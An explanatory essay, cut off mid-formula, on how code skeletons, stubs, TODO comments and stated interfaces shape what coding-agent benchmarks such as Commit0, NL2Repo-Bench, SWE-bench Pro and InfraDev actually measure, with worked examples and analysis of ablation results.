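# Code skeletons and TODO stubs in AI agent evaluations: what they test and what they leave out

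## What a code skeleton gives an agent and what it decides in advance

A code skeleton is a partly written program whose files, functions and types are in place but some or all of whose working code is missing. Researchers who test AI systems on programming often provide a skeleton with the task, sometimes with comments that mark each gap and explain how to fill it. The skeleton makes answers easy to grade automatically. It also settles part of the problem before the AI system begins, and the final score doesn't show how large that part was.

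The systems under test are mostly coding agents. A coding agent is a language model that works on a programming task in steps. It reads files, writes code, runs the code, looks at the result and tries again. Software called the agent harness passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the output. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. The harness can greatly affect the score. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 scored 2.7% with the worst harness and 28.3% with the best on the same software repair tasks.

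Graders usually rely on tests, which are short programs that run the agent's code on known inputs and check the results. In SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, the agent receives a report and the project's code. Hidden tests, which the agent does not see, then check that the bug is gone and that everything else still works. Tests can reject a correct solution (a false negative) or accept a wrong or incomplete one (a false positive).

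"Pass rate" can mean the share of tests that a solution passes or the share of tasks on which the solution passes every test, so it helps to check which one a paper uses. A program that passes 95 of its 100 tests scores 95% by the first measure but counts as a failed task by the second.

### The parts of a template

A function's signature is its name and inputs, plus the types of its inputs and result if the programmer states them. A stub is a function or class with a name and inputs but an empty or placeholder body. In Python, the placeholder is usually `pass`. A TODO comment marks what the agent should write and sometimes how to write it. A solution's interface is the set of names, signatures and file locations that other code, including the tests, uses to call it.

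*Skeleton Coding* (Golatkar, Achille and colleagues, 2026) defines a code skeleton as a partial abstraction of a program. It describes the program's data types, module boundaries, permitted calls and data flow, and function signatures, but leaves out the implementation. A starter solution, by contrast, already works, and the agent's job is to improve it. For example, the prompt in *FML-bench* (2025), an evaluation of machine learning agents, gives the agent starter files and the results they achieve. The agent may not edit files marked as read-only.

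The idea of a program with holes is older than language models. Golatkar and colleagues trace it to program sketching, in which a programmer fixes the structure of a solution and a search procedure fills in the details. The format became standard for language models with HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) released the set to test Codex, an early code-writing model. Each prompt contained a header, a signature and a docstring, which is a plain description at the top of a function, often with sample inputs and outputs. The model wrote the body, and an average of 7.7 tests per problem checked it.

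Earlier evaluations compared a model's text with a reference answer, which penalises a program that does the same thing with different code. Running the code avoids that problem, but a test has to call the function by name, and the signature in the prompt fixed that name.

HumanEval also popularised the pass@k score, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts passes all the tests. The researchers generated *n* = 200 attempts per problem, counted the *c* correct ones, and averaged $1-\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$ over the problems. The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts drawn at random from the *n* are all wrong. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each. *ClassEval-Pro* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models now pass 90%.

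A coding problem doesn't need a template if the program prints its answer, because a grader can compare the printed text without using any names from inside the program. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (2021), published two months before HumanEval, generally provides no starter code for problems solved by a program that reads typed input and prints an answer, but does provide it, usually as a function header, when the solution must be a function that returns a value.

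### One task, four prompts

Suppose an evaluator wants an agent to summarise a log file, the running record that a server keeps of what happens to it. The shortest prompt gives the required behaviour and stops there:

```
Write a program that summarises a server log. Each line of the log holds a
time, a level (INFO, WARN or ERROR) and a message, separated by single spaces.
Report how many lines there are at each of the three levels, and which error
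message occurs most often. Skip any line that does not fit this format.
```

With this behaviour-only prompt, the agent could write the program in Rust, in JavaScript or as a few shell commands. It could print the report or save it as a web page. Now suppose that the evaluator's hidden test is this one:

```python
from logsum import summarise

def test_summary(tmp_path):
    log = tmp_path / "server.log"
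    log.write_text("09:14:02 ERROR disk full\n"
                   "09:14:05 INFO retrying\n"
                   "09:14:09 ERROR bad checksum\n")
    assert summarise(str(log)) == {
        "counts": {"INFO": 1, "WARN": 0, "ERROR": 2},
        "top_error": "bad checksum"}
```

Almost every correct program would fail it. To pass, the agent would have to guess the file name, the function name, the form of the result and the two labels inside it. A fairer evaluator keeps the opening paragraph and adds a description of the interface:

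```
Write the program in Python, in a file called logsum.py. Define a function
summarise(path) that takes the path of a log file and returns a dictionary
with two keys. "counts" maps each of the three levels to its number of lines.
"top_error" holds the most frequent error message, or None if there is none.
```

This named-interface prompt lets the test find the function. It fixes the language, one file and one function, and the inside of the program is still the agent's to design. A stub prompt goes further. Here the evaluator follows the opening paragraph with a skeleton:

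```python
# Complete logsum.py. Keep all names, inputs and result types as they are.

def parse_line(line: str) -> tuple[str, str] | None:
    """Return the level and the message, or None if the line does not fit."""
    pass

def count_levels(entries: list[tuple[str, str]]) -> dict[str, int]:
    """Return the number of entries at each of the three levels."""
    pass

def top_error(entries: list[tuple[str, str]]) -> str | None:
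    """Return the most frequent error message, or None if there is none."""
    pass

def summarise(path: str) -> dict:
    """Return {"counts": ..., "top_error": ...} for the log at this path."""
    pass
```

The agent now faces four small problems instead of one. Less obviously, `list` in the signatures means that the program collects all the entries in memory before it counts anything. That is harmless for a short log but a poor design for a hundred-gigabyte one, and an agent that would have counted line by line has to work around the stubs.

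In the TODO prompt, finally, the evaluator writes out the steps:

```python
# Complete logsum.py. Work through the TODO comments in order.

def parse_line(line: str) -> tuple[str, str] | None:
    # TODO 1: Split the line at its first two spaces. Return None if that
    # gives fewer than three parts or if the level is unknown.
    pass

def count_levels(entries: list[tuple[str, str]]) -> dict[str, int]:
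    # TODO 2: Start all three levels at zero. Add one for each entry.
    pass

def top_error(entries: list[tuple[str, str]]) -> str | None:
    # TODO 3: Count the ERROR messages in a Counter. If several share the
    # highest count, return the one that comes first in the alphabet.
    pass

def summarise(path: str) -> dict:
    # TODO 4: Parse every line, drop the Nones, call the two functions above
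    # and return {"counts": ..., "top_error": ...}.
    pass
```

The table shows who makes each decision under the four prompts.

| Decision | Behaviour only | Named interface | Stubs | Stubs with TODO comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Agent | Evaluator | Evaluator | Evaluator |
| File layout | Agent | Evaluator for one file; agent for any others | Evaluator | Evaluator |
| Division into functions | Agent | Agent, except for `summarise` | Evaluator; agent may add helpers | Evaluator; agent may add helpers |
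| Data structures | Agent | Agent, except for the result | Evaluator between functions, agent inside them | Evaluator, nearly all |
| Algorithm | Agent | Agent | Agent, within each function | Evaluator |
| Order of work | Agent | Agent | Agent | Evaluator |
| When the work is finished | Agent | Agent | Agent, with four gaps as a checklist | Agent, with four numbered steps as a checklist |

A programmer faces the decisions near the top of the table first. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation that supplies no skeleton, lists the choice of language, code organisation, data structures and error handling as questions that come up before anyone writes code. An agent can also make these choices and then write a skeleton for itself. *Repo0* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that plans a project's components, generates an importable skeleton for each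 one, writes tests and only then fills in the code. Its half-finished files look like the skeletons an evaluation might supply, but the agent designed them itself.

The order in which a model fills in a skeleton can change its score substantially when the skeleton is large, though it seems to matter little with four short functions. For ClassEval-Pro, Chen and colleagues gave five models 300 skeletons of whole classes (a class is a bundle of functions that share data) and varied the order of work. Starting with the functions on which others depend raised weaker models' scores by up to 9.4 percentage points. When models wrote each piece without seeing the others, scores were as low as 1.3%. The researchers imposed these orders, so we can't infer from the results how much a numbered list helps an agent that can go back and revise.

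The last row depends on the harness as well as the prompt. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), agents question a simulated client before they build anything, and they decide when to stop asking and when to submit. The FML-bench prompt has the agent continue until it reaches a limit on the number of rounds. In either case, a skeleton adds a visible stopping point, because the work looks complete once no `pass` remains, even though it may not be. An agent with the behaviour-only prompt has to work out for itself whether the work is complete.

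### Information, help and limits

A template can give the agent information it needs in order to be graded, help it solve the task, and limit which solutions are allowed. These purposes are easy to confuse because the same lines of code often serve more than one.

The name `summarise` matters only for grading. An agent that isn't told the name can write a good program and still fail the tests. Anthropic describes an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, that found a similar problem. A prompt asked for a script without saying where to put it, but the tests looked in one particular place.

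The division into four functions helps the agent by leaving it less to work out, though it could pass the test without that help. Limits rule out programs that would otherwise work. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) includes a prompt that consists largely of limits. The model must start from the exact method declaration, use only modules that the file already imports, and put any small helper function inside the method.

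TODO 3 in the log summariser gives the agent grading information, helps it and limits how it can solve the task. The alphabetical tie-breaking rule is grading information, because the test contains a tie and the opening paragraph doesn't mention ties. Without that rule, an agent that used `Counter`, Python's built-in tally, in the usual way would return "disk full", the tied message it encountered first, and fail. Mentioning `Counter` helps the agent but also limits it, since an agent that instead sorted the messages and counted each run of identical ones would not be following the instructions.

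The hidden test can't enforce that limit because it checks only what the function returns. Golatkar and colleagues prove more generally that when only some of the programs with the right input-output behavior are acceptable, the chance of getting an acceptable one has a ceiling that no number of output tests can raise. The limit therefore has an effect only if the agent obeys it or a grader reads the code.

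An evaluator can separate the three. If the evaluator added one sentence to the named-interface prompt saying that ties go to the message that comes first alphabetically, the agent would have all the information it needs for grading and could still choose its own method.

Golatkar and colleagues measured how much different descriptions of a program help agents rebuild it. They generated the descriptions from finished programs, hid the original code and had four models rebuild it. On 13 Python libraries, the mean share of tests passed was 29.0% with the task description alone and 74.2% with the best description of structure. On 35 smaller problems, it rose from 71.7% to 89.2%. Descriptions and examples of behaviour added at most 9.4 points. Some of the gain on the libraries may come from information about the grading, although the plain task description already covered the public functions.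 The comparison is cleaner on 20 ProgramBench tasks, where the tests run the finished program from outside, so internal names can't affect the result. Although the agents could also run the original program as often as they liked, a skeleton with a short contract for each function raised the mean from 64.0% to 70.9%. I think most of that gain came from help with the programming rather than information about the grading.

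Their explanation is that a structure narrows the set of programs an agent might write. Let *D* be the tests the agent has been shown, *S* a possible structure and *G* the set of acceptable programs. Without a skeleton, the chance of success is an average over the structures the agent might choose:

$$p(G \mid D) = \sum_S p(S \mid D)\, p_S(G \mid D)$$

Supplying a skeleton replaces the agent's average performance across the structures it might have chosen with its performance under one structure. This helps if the agent does better under the given structure than under its own choices, and it can hurt if the agent does worse. In principle, the difference between skeletons can be very large. Golatkar and colleagues construct a case with two skeletons that each allow 2<sup>d</sup> different programs. Under one, each test rules out at most one program, and identifying the right one takes 2<sup>d</sup>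 − 1 tests. Under the other, each test rules out half of the wrong programs, and *d* tests are enough. For *d* = 10, the first skeleton requires 1,023 tests and the second requires 10.

The theorem assumes an agent that uses every piece of information perfectly, and real models don't. When the researchers added correct but very detailed contracts to their best skeletons, pass rates fell, especially for smaller models. Polandra, Higo and Kula (2026), in *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation*, also found that more instruction is not reliably better. They tried all 31 combinations of five kinds of instruction on five small Python libraries. Gemma 4 produced partly working libraries most often with function descriptions, while GPT-5.4 produced fully working ones most often with step-by-step reconstruction instructions. The models wrote the instruction files themselves,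 so a weak result may reflect a badly written file as much as an unhelpful kind of instruction.

### What the score is evidence of

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability it is said to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the term to a 1955 psychology paper by Cronbach and Meehl. Psychologists needed it because nobody can directly observe a trait such as personality, and much the same is true of programming ability.

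Suppose an agent passes the log summariser's tests in 95 of 100 attempts with the TODO prompt. This is good evidence that it can turn precise instructions into short Python functions, but weak evidence that it can design a program, because the evaluator did the designing. If the same agent then scores zero with the behaviour-only prompt and the same hidden test, that is no evidence of poor design, because the agent had no way of knowing what function name the test expected. The validity of a score depends on the claim it is used to support, so a template that is fine for one claim can be useless for another.

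*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity. Its recommendations include controlling for unrelated tasks that may affect the results and assessing how format constraints affect performance. For the log summariser, an evaluator could run the same agent on the named-interface prompt and the TODO prompt, with the rule about ties in both. Both prompts would then contain the same grading information, so the gap between the two scores would come from the help the skeleton gives and the limits it sets.

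## How benchmark designers build skeletons and why they say they need them

Benchmark designers usually make a skeleton by removing working code from a finished, well-tested program, so that the program's own tests can grade the code the agent writes in its place. How much of the original design remains depends on what they remove and how much of it they describe in the written instructions.

### Emptying a finished library

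Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Commit0*, did this to 54 Python libraries, which are packages of code that other programs call. They picked libraries with thorough manuals and with tests that run over 90% of the code. The agent gets the emptied library, the manual and the tests, and has to write code until the tests pass. A script does the emptying, one file at a time:

1. It parses the file into a syntax tree, a data structure in which every function, class and statement is a branch.
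2. It sorts the functions into public ones, which users of the library call, and private ones, which only the library itself calls. Any function with a docstring counts as public.
3. It replaces the body of every public function with `pass` and deletes every private function.
4. It turns the tree back into source code.

Suppose the log summariser from the previous section were a finished library:

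```python
from collections import Counter

LEVELS = ("INFO", "WARN", "ERROR")

def summarise(path: str) -> dict:
    """Return {"counts": ..., "top_error": ...} for the log at this path."""
    with open(path) as log:
        entries = [e for e in map(_parse, log) if e]
    errors = Counter(text for level, text in entries if level == "ERROR")
    return {"counts": {k: sum(level == k for level, _ in entries) for k in LEVELS},
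            "top_error": min(errors, key=lambda m: (-errors[m], m), default=None)}

def _parse(line):
    parts = line.rstrip("\n").split(" ", 2)
    return parts[1:] if len(parts) == 3 and parts[1] in LEVELS else None
```

The script would reduce it to this:

```python
from collections import Counter

LEVELS = ("INFO", "WARN", "ERROR")

def summarise(path: str) -> dict:
    """Return {"counts": ..., "top_error": ...} for the log at this path."""
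    pass
```

(The paper doesn't specify whether docstrings stay in the files, but the manual describes the functions either way.)

The skeleton keeps the file name, the signature, the import and the list of levels. It omits the helper `_parse`, so the agent has to work out how to split a line and whether to do that in a separate function. But the leftover import of `Counter` shows how the original author counted things. Real files contain such clues too. Portalocker is a library that stops two programs from writing to the same file at once. Its emptied main file still contains the line `LOCKER = fcntl.flock`, which names the operating system function that does the locking.

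When the task is a whole library, the agent starts with the directory tree, the classes, most of the public functions and the imports between files. Most of the libraries have fewer than 250 public functions to fill in, though the number can exceed 1,300. The agent has to devise the algorithms, the private helpers and most of the internal data structures.

Portalocker also shows how the docstring rule can go wrong. Its two main functions, `lock` and `unlock`, were removed without leaving stubs, presumably because they had no docstrings. The only `pass` left in the file was in a class that needed no more code. When Zhao and colleagues told their agent to fill in each `pass`, it changed nothing, and every test failed because the library couldn't load. When they asked it to complete the whole file, it wrote both functions. On a subset of 16 smaller libraries, the agent passed 17.8% of tests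 when it worked file by file and 12.4% when it worked `pass` by `pass`.

The researchers' harness used the surviving imports to choose an order of work, starting with the files that other files depend on. A random order did better, with 22% of tests passing instead of 17%, because building on a wrong implementation did more harm than building on an empty one.

Unlike in SWE-bench, the agent can read the tests and run them any number of times. With that feedback, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the 16 smaller libraries rose from 17.8% to 29.3%. OpenHands, an open-source agent harness, reached 43.0% on those 16 and 15.3% on all 54. These scores are now only of historical interest, since models have improved greatly since 2024.

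### An empty folder and a long document

*NL2Repo-Bench* (Ding, Long and colleagues, 2025) objects that Commit0 provides the agent with the project structure and function signatures. In its evaluation, the agent starts with an empty folder and a single document, and must produce a complete, installable Python library without ever seeing the tests. The paper describes this as generation with "no scaffolding or signatures", where scaffolding means a ready-made project structure. Each of the 104 tasks is based on a real library of between 300 and 120,000 lines.

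The documents average about 18,800 tokens (words or pieces of words). To write them, annotators ran a scanner over each finished library to extract the name, signature and location of every class and function, then described what each one does, what it takes and what it returns. Their guidelines also require the complete directory layout, except for the tests, and import paths that match those in the test files. Reviewers checked that the signatures were correct.

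The claim is therefore only partly true. The agent gets no code files to fill in, but it does get the information that Commit0 puts into its stubs, including signatures. It may get more, because the guidelines call for every function in the library, whereas Commit0 deletes the private ones. The agent still has to create the files, set up the packaging, connect the modules and write all the code.

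Other researchers disagree about how to classify the benchmark. In their paper on Repo0, Chen and colleagues group it with Commit0 as a benchmark with "clear structural priors" and point out that its documents contain the original library's architecture. *CodeTeam* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies it as "entirely unconstrained generation". Chen and colleagues' description is more accurate, because an agent that follows the documents has few decisions to make about files, functions or names.

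Ding and colleagues included so much because the original tests call functions by name, and leaving one of those functions out of the document could make a task impossible. Even so, mismatched signatures and class attributes were a common cause of failure. The paper doesn't count these failures or trace them to their source, so it's unclear how often the agent overlooked a detail and how often the document lacked one.

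The best score was 40.2% of tests, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness. No model passed every test for more than five of the 104 libraries. Models sometimes failed because they misjudged when to stop, which is harder to know without stubs to fill in. Qwen3-Thinking declared its work finished within 100 rounds on 49.0% of tasks. On 84.5% of tasks, GPT-5 never declared its work finished, often because it had paused to wait for a user's reply. The empty folder can't fully explain these failures, though, since Claude Sonnet 4 almost always carried on to the end.

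In further experiments with Claude Sonnet 4.5, increasing the limit on rounds from 50 to 200 steadily improved the model's score, but rounds beyond 200 added little. Letting the model read all the tests while it worked had a much larger effect, raising its score from 40.2% to 59.4% and the number of libraries that passed every test from 3 to 18.

Ding and colleagues conclude from the remaining 40% that the main obstacle is coordinating a large program, not a lack of information. The breakdown by size partly supports this, since the gain was 21.4 points on the smallest libraries and only 10.5 on the largest. But the overall gain of 19 points also means the tests gave the agent a good deal that it hadn't got from the document. Tests contain exact names and expected outputs, and they let an agent check its progress. The experiment can't separate these benefits. Neither experiment removed the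 directory layout or the signatures, so we don't know how much those helped.

Wang and colleagues later ran all 104 tasks with several systems in which multiple agents divide the work. Their own system, CodeTeam, passed 48.2% of tests on average, which was not clearly better than the strongest general-purpose system they had adapted. None of the 520 attempts passed all of a library's tests. Because the harnesses differ, the rise from 40.2% to 48.2% isn't good evidence of progress.

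### Smaller gaps and design diagrams

Designers can also leave most of a program intact. *SWE-Hub* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese company Baidu that turns existing code into tasks for training and testing agents. One part, SWE-Architect, records which tests run which code and looks for a group of functions that belong together and depend little on the rest. It removes those functions' bodies but keeps the files, imports, type declarations and all other code. Two AI agents then write a requirements document with signatures and examples, and hidden tests grade the solution. The paper reports no scores for agents on these tasks.

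Another part of the same system uses stubs to create bugs. It replaces a working function with a stub, has a model rewrite the function, and keeps the new version if a test that used to pass now fails. This works because models that fill in a stub often fail to handle edge cases such as empty lists. A signature shows how to call a function but omits much of what the function has to do.

*RealBench* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) supplies a design but no code. For each of 61 repositories, the model receives a description of the requirements and two diagrams in UML, a standard notation for software designs. The package diagram shows the modules and the imports between them. The class diagram lists every class with its attributes and methods, including the methods' parameters and return types. The model receives both diagrams as structured text. It then writes the repository, either all at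 once or file by file, and tests check individual functions, methods and classes.

| | Commit0 | NL2Repo-Bench | SWE-Architect | RealBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting files | Emptied library | None | Library with one group of functions emptied | None |
| Project layout | In the files | In the document | In the files | In the package diagram |
| Signatures | In the stubs | In the document | In the stubs and the document | In the class diagram |
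| Private helpers | Deleted | Described, under the guidelines | Kept, with some bodies removed | In the class diagram |
| Tests during the work | Visible | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

All four therefore fix the project's layout and the names of its main parts. They differ mostly in where they put that information.

### The reasons designers give

Of the reasons for using skeletons, automatic grading comes closest to being a necessity. Zhao and colleagues want tasks that even experts struggle to solve but that a computer can still check, so they have people specify the functions and write tests that call them by name. SWE-bench Pro, a harder variant of SWE-bench, lists the names its tests use for the same reason. This justifies giving the agent the names that the tests call, but not the whole directory tree or the signatures of internal helpers.

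Designers can also avoid relying on internal names by testing a program from the outside. ProgramBench does this partly because its designers think skeletons settle too much in advance. Li, Ben-Israel and colleagues (2026) do the same in *RepoMod-Bench*, which tests agents that modernise existing code. They call this implementation-agnostic testing.

Chen and colleagues avoided the problem another way when they evaluated Repo0. Two engineers deleted the structural hints and interface details from an existing benchmark's task descriptions. A model then rewrote the original tests to fit whatever the agent had built. To limit bias, the researchers used different models to write the code and to rewrite the tests.

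This approach is expensive and sometimes rejects correct code. When three original libraries went through the same process, between 94.1% and 96.3% of the tasks passed, so roughly one correct answer in 20 failed. On the largest of the three projects, with DeepSeek V3.2 as the agent's model, evaluation accounted for about $73 of the $100 total. A fixed interface is cheaper and more predictable, which is a good reason to use one but doesn't make it necessary.

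Designers also want to be sure that each task has a solution. Zeng and colleagues keep the code they remove as a "golden patch". Putting it back makes the tests pass, which shows that at least one correct answer exists. The agent may still lack the information to find that answer, as with the log summariser's unstated rule about ties.

Ding and colleagues looked for gaps of this kind by running agents on the tasks and having a senior engineer examine every failed test. When the document or the test environment was at fault, they corrected it. This is better evidence that a task is fair than a golden patch is, although it relies on the engineer's judgement about what caused each failure.

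A template can also separate the skill of writing code from the skill of designing it. The results on RealBench suggest that these skills are distinct, because models followed a design much better than they wrote working code. When they had both diagrams and worked file by file, they produced 83% of the classes, functions and methods in the design but passed only 16% of the tests (averages over six models and four sizes of repository).

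Designers often claim to test more than the skill they have isolated. Zhao and colleagues describe filling in their stubs as writing a library "from scratch". Zeng and colleagues criticise tasks with fixed signatures because agents can succeed at them without making architectural decisions. Yet they list architectural planning among the abilities SWE-Architect assesses, even though it deliberately preserves the architecture around the gaps.

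Memory makes the separation even less clear, because the names in a skeleton may be enough for a model to recognise a well-known library from its training data. Zhao and colleagues compared the agent's functions with the originals and found that each was either a copy or substantially different, and that short functions were more often copies. They concluded from the low overall scores that memory wasn't a major factor, but this argument gets weaker as scores rise.

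Showing that a template isolates the intended skill, or has any other intended effect, requires a comparison in which only the template changes; a description of the template isn't enough. Of these four benchmarks, only RealBench includes anything close to such a comparison. Li and colleagues removed the class diagrams but kept the requirements and the package diagrams. When models worked file by file, the share of tests they passed fell from about 16% to about 4%. The researchers conclude that detailed designs are very important for generating whole repositories.

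However, the class diagrams also contained method names that the tests call. Without the diagrams, the share of expected components that models produced fell from 83% to 46%, and a test can't pass if the function it calls doesn't exist. Missing names probably don't explain the whole drop in test scores, because human ratings of how well each repository met its requirements also fell, from an average of 1.54 to 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 4, and exact names should matter much less for those ratings. So the diagrams probably did help with the programming, but we can't tell from the test scores how much of the drop came from losing that help and how much from losing the names.

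Designers also commonly say that skeletons make scores comparable. If every agent starts with the same material and faces the same tests, differences in score should reflect differences between agents. NL2Repo-Bench does fairly well by this standard, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 39.2% and 40.2% in three different harnesses. On Commit0, changing how a single harness presented the stubs changed the score by more than five points. An agent can also lose points on Commit0 for reasons unrelated to programming. The prompt includes a warning that altering a stub's whitespace will lead to a score of zero, because the harness finds the code to replace by matching its text.

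The formula from Golatkar and colleagues in the previous section implies that a shared template may not be neutral. It could help a poor designer and hold back a good one, and so change which of them ranks higher.

Cost also influences benchmark design. Zeng and colleagues argue that having agents rebuild entire repositories is neither scalable nor well controlled. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues spent about $99 to run Claude 3.5 Sonnet with test feedback on Commit0's 16 smaller libraries, and decided that doing the same for all 54 would be too expensive. Skeletons also take little work to make, because a script can remove the function bodies from any suitable library.

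These are good arguments for small tasks, but an evaluator could get a small task by choosing a small program and describing only its behaviour. SWE-Architect's tasks may also be unrepresentative, because it looks for code that depends little on the code around it. It will therefore tend to pass over tangled code, which is often the hardest to work on.

Finally, some designers say templates resemble real work. Li and colleagues argue that developers in companies typically write code from a structured design rather than from raw requirements. They associate the class diagrams with waterfall development, in which a team completes the design before coding, and the package diagrams alone with agile development, in which teams write down less in advance. Zhao and colleagues similarly compare Commit0 to test-driven development, in which programmers write the tests first. For a company that plans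 to give agents finished designs, a RealBench score is probably more informative than a score on a task with no design.

But a real design comes before the code, whereas RealBench's diagrams were made from finished repositories. A program called Understand drew them, and people then corrected them to match the code. A team starting a project has no design this complete or accurate. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that documentation and tests are often incomplete or still changing in practice. Chen and colleagues add that developers often find out while coding that they need to split one component or merge two others. An agent that works from a Commit0 skeleton or a RealBench diagram never has to discover that the design is wrong.

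## Experiments that withhold the interface

Removing the class diagrams from RealBench took away both design help and names that the tests call. Most experiments that withhold an interface have this problem. Scores fall, sometimes to zero, but this could be because agents program worse without the interface or because good programs fail the tests when their functions have the wrong names.

### SWE-bench Pro's three-part prompt

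*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 tasks based on changes from 41 code repositories. In each task, an agent has to fix a bug or add a feature, and hidden tests grade the result. The prompt has a problem statement, a list of requirements, and an interface if the solution adds or changes public classes or functions. In one task, the agent has to make Google Books a backup source of information for Open Library, a project that aims to create a web page for every published book.

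| Part of the prompt | Contents | Example from the Open Library task |
|---|---|---|
| Problem statement | What is wrong or missing, in the style of a bug report or feature request | Look a book up in Google Books when the Amazon lookup fails |
| Requirements | Details of behaviour that the tests check | Use Google Books only if the request sets both `high_priority=true` and `stage_import=true` |
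| Interface | Names, signatures and file locations of the public classes and functions that the original programmers added or changed | `fetch_google_book`, in `scripts/affiliate_server.py`, takes an ISBN and returns a dictionary or `None` |

Deng and colleagues use each project's own tests unchanged. They include the interface to prevent a common false negative, in which a valid solution fails because its names differ from those in the tests.

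The requirements and the interface overlap, and each mixes information needed for grading with help in solving the task. In the Open Library task, the requirements also name a function, `stage_from_google_books`, and the file it belongs in. The interface reveals some of the design by putting fetching a record and processing it in separate functions, and by describing a class that collects up to ten Amazon identifiers and looks them up together.

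### One drop, two explanations

Deng and colleagues then ran an ablation that removed the requirements and the interface, leaving two models with only the problem statement. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, fell from 25.9% of tasks solved to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. Each attempt could take at most 50 turns and cost at most $2. The ablation removed the requirements and the interface together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

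They attribute the drop to false negatives. They argue that without the extra details, agents submit a wider variety of solutions, while the tests still accept only a narrow set. This must explain some of the drop, but the researchers didn't count the false negatives, and the scores alone can't show how common they were.

A simple formula shows why. Suppose the tests never accept a wrong solution. The observed pass rate *P* is then the share of tasks that the agent solves correctly, *C*, multiplied by the share of those correct solutions that the tests accept, *A*:

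$$P = C \times A$$

GPT-5's pass rate with the problem statement alone was 8.4/25.9 ≈ 0.32 of its rate with the full prompt. (For Claude Opus 4.1, the ratio was 0.36.) A fall in either factor, or a smaller fall in both, could produce that ratio. The table below assumes, for simplicity, that the tests accepted every correct solution when GPT-5 had the full prompt.

| What changed without the requirements and interface | Correct solutions (*C*) | Share accepted (*A*) | Observed pass rate (*P*) |
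|---|---|---|---|
| Only the tests' verdicts | 25.9% | 32.4% | 8.4% |
| Only the agent's success | 8.4% | 100% | 8.4% |
| Both, equally | 14.7% | 57% | 8.4% |

In the first row, false negatives are the whole explanation. This fits the researchers' statement that agents should be able to solve a task from the problem statement alone. If that is true, the tests rejected about two of every three correct solutions. But the researchers also say that the requirements add detail on what an agent needs to solve the task, which suggests that *C* fell too.

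The split also depends on what counts as correct. Suppose an agent that has only the problem statement makes Open Library consult Google Books for every failed lookup, whether or not the request sets the two parameters. Its program satisfies the problem statement but violates one of the requirements. If the problem statement is the standard, the tests have rejected a correct solution. The agent is wrong if the requirements are the standard, but it had no way of knowing about the one it violated.

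The $2 cost limit may also have affected the results. GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the tasks, rather than 25.9%, in the paper's main results, for which the researchers mention the turn limit but no cost limit. An agent with a shorter prompt probably has to read more code before it can start writing, so a cost limit may hurt it more. Some of the drop from shortening the prompt could therefore come from agents that reached the limit, and the ablation would need a larger budget to rule this out.

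Withholding the details also left the benchmark with little ability to rank the two models. GPT-5 led by 3.2 percentage points with the full prompt but by only 0.2 with the shorter one, a gap well within sampling error.

### Newer versions of the experiment

In *FeatureBench*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed only the interface from the prompt. In each task, an agent must rebuild a feature cut out of a Python library, usually with the rest of the library still in place. The normal prompt describes the feature and gives the signatures and import paths that the tests use. On a random subset of 30 tasks, they deleted the signatures and paths. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 10.0% to 3.3%, and GPT-5.1-Codex's fell from 20.0% to 16.7%.

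The evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that clear interfaces are critical to agents' reasoning and programming. The experiment used 30 tasks, so those percentages mean that Gemini went from solving three tasks to one and GPT-5.1-Codex from six to five. The experiment also can't separate worse programming from false negatives, though it leaves the description of the feature unchanged.

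More surprisingly, GPT-5.1-Codex still solved five tasks. The tests call functions by name, so the agent needed the right names. It may have inferred them from the surrounding code or learned them in training, since the libraries are public. Zhou and colleagues don't investigate how it got them. The effect of deleting an interface from a prompt will therefore depend partly on how easily the agent can recover the names.

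The same paper shows how much an interface leaves out. When agents could read the tests as well as the interface, Gemini's score rose from 10.0% to 60.0% and GPT-5.1-Codex's from 20.0% to 63.3%.

*InfraDev* (Deng, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect. Its 36 tasks come from pull requests (proposed code changes) for three systems that train and run large AI models. On the 19 tasks from Megatron-LM, software for training language models, GPT-6 Sol solved 52.6% with prompts the researchers had prepared for the benchmark, but neither it nor DeepSeek V4 Pro solved any with the original GitHub descriptions.

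The researchers argue that a prompt without the necessary names makes capable agents fail for reasons unrelated to the task. We would expect a score of zero if every task's tests call at least one name that an agent can't guess. *A* would then be zero, and *P* would be zero however well the agents programmed. The result is strong evidence that when tests depend on names, the prompt must include them, but it doesn't show how many of the agents' programs worked. The original descriptions also left out some of the behaviour that the tests check, so this experiment, like SWE-bench Pro's, removed two things at once.

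InfraDev's prepared prompts are a good model of how to state what the tests require while giving little help with the solution. A program lists the names that the original solution introduced and the tests refer to. An AI agent then writes a prompt with those names and the behaviour the tests check, but leaves out algorithms, formulas and numerical constants. An automatic check rejects the prompt if any listed name is missing, and a second agent rejects it if it gives away part of the solution. SWE-bench Pro's interface is broader because it covers every public class and function that the original programmers added or changed.

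InfraDev also shows that the formula's assumption about false positives can be badly wrong. It adds tests, called hidden probes, for promises in each pull request that its own tests didn't check. One pull request was supposed to save traffic by sending only the model weights that had changed. Its probe counts the weights sent and rejects a patch that sends 65,536 when only 655 have changed. Of the 216 solutions from six models, 102 passed all the original tests, but 33 of those 102 failed the probes.

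If *F* is the share of wrong solutions that the tests accept, the full formula is

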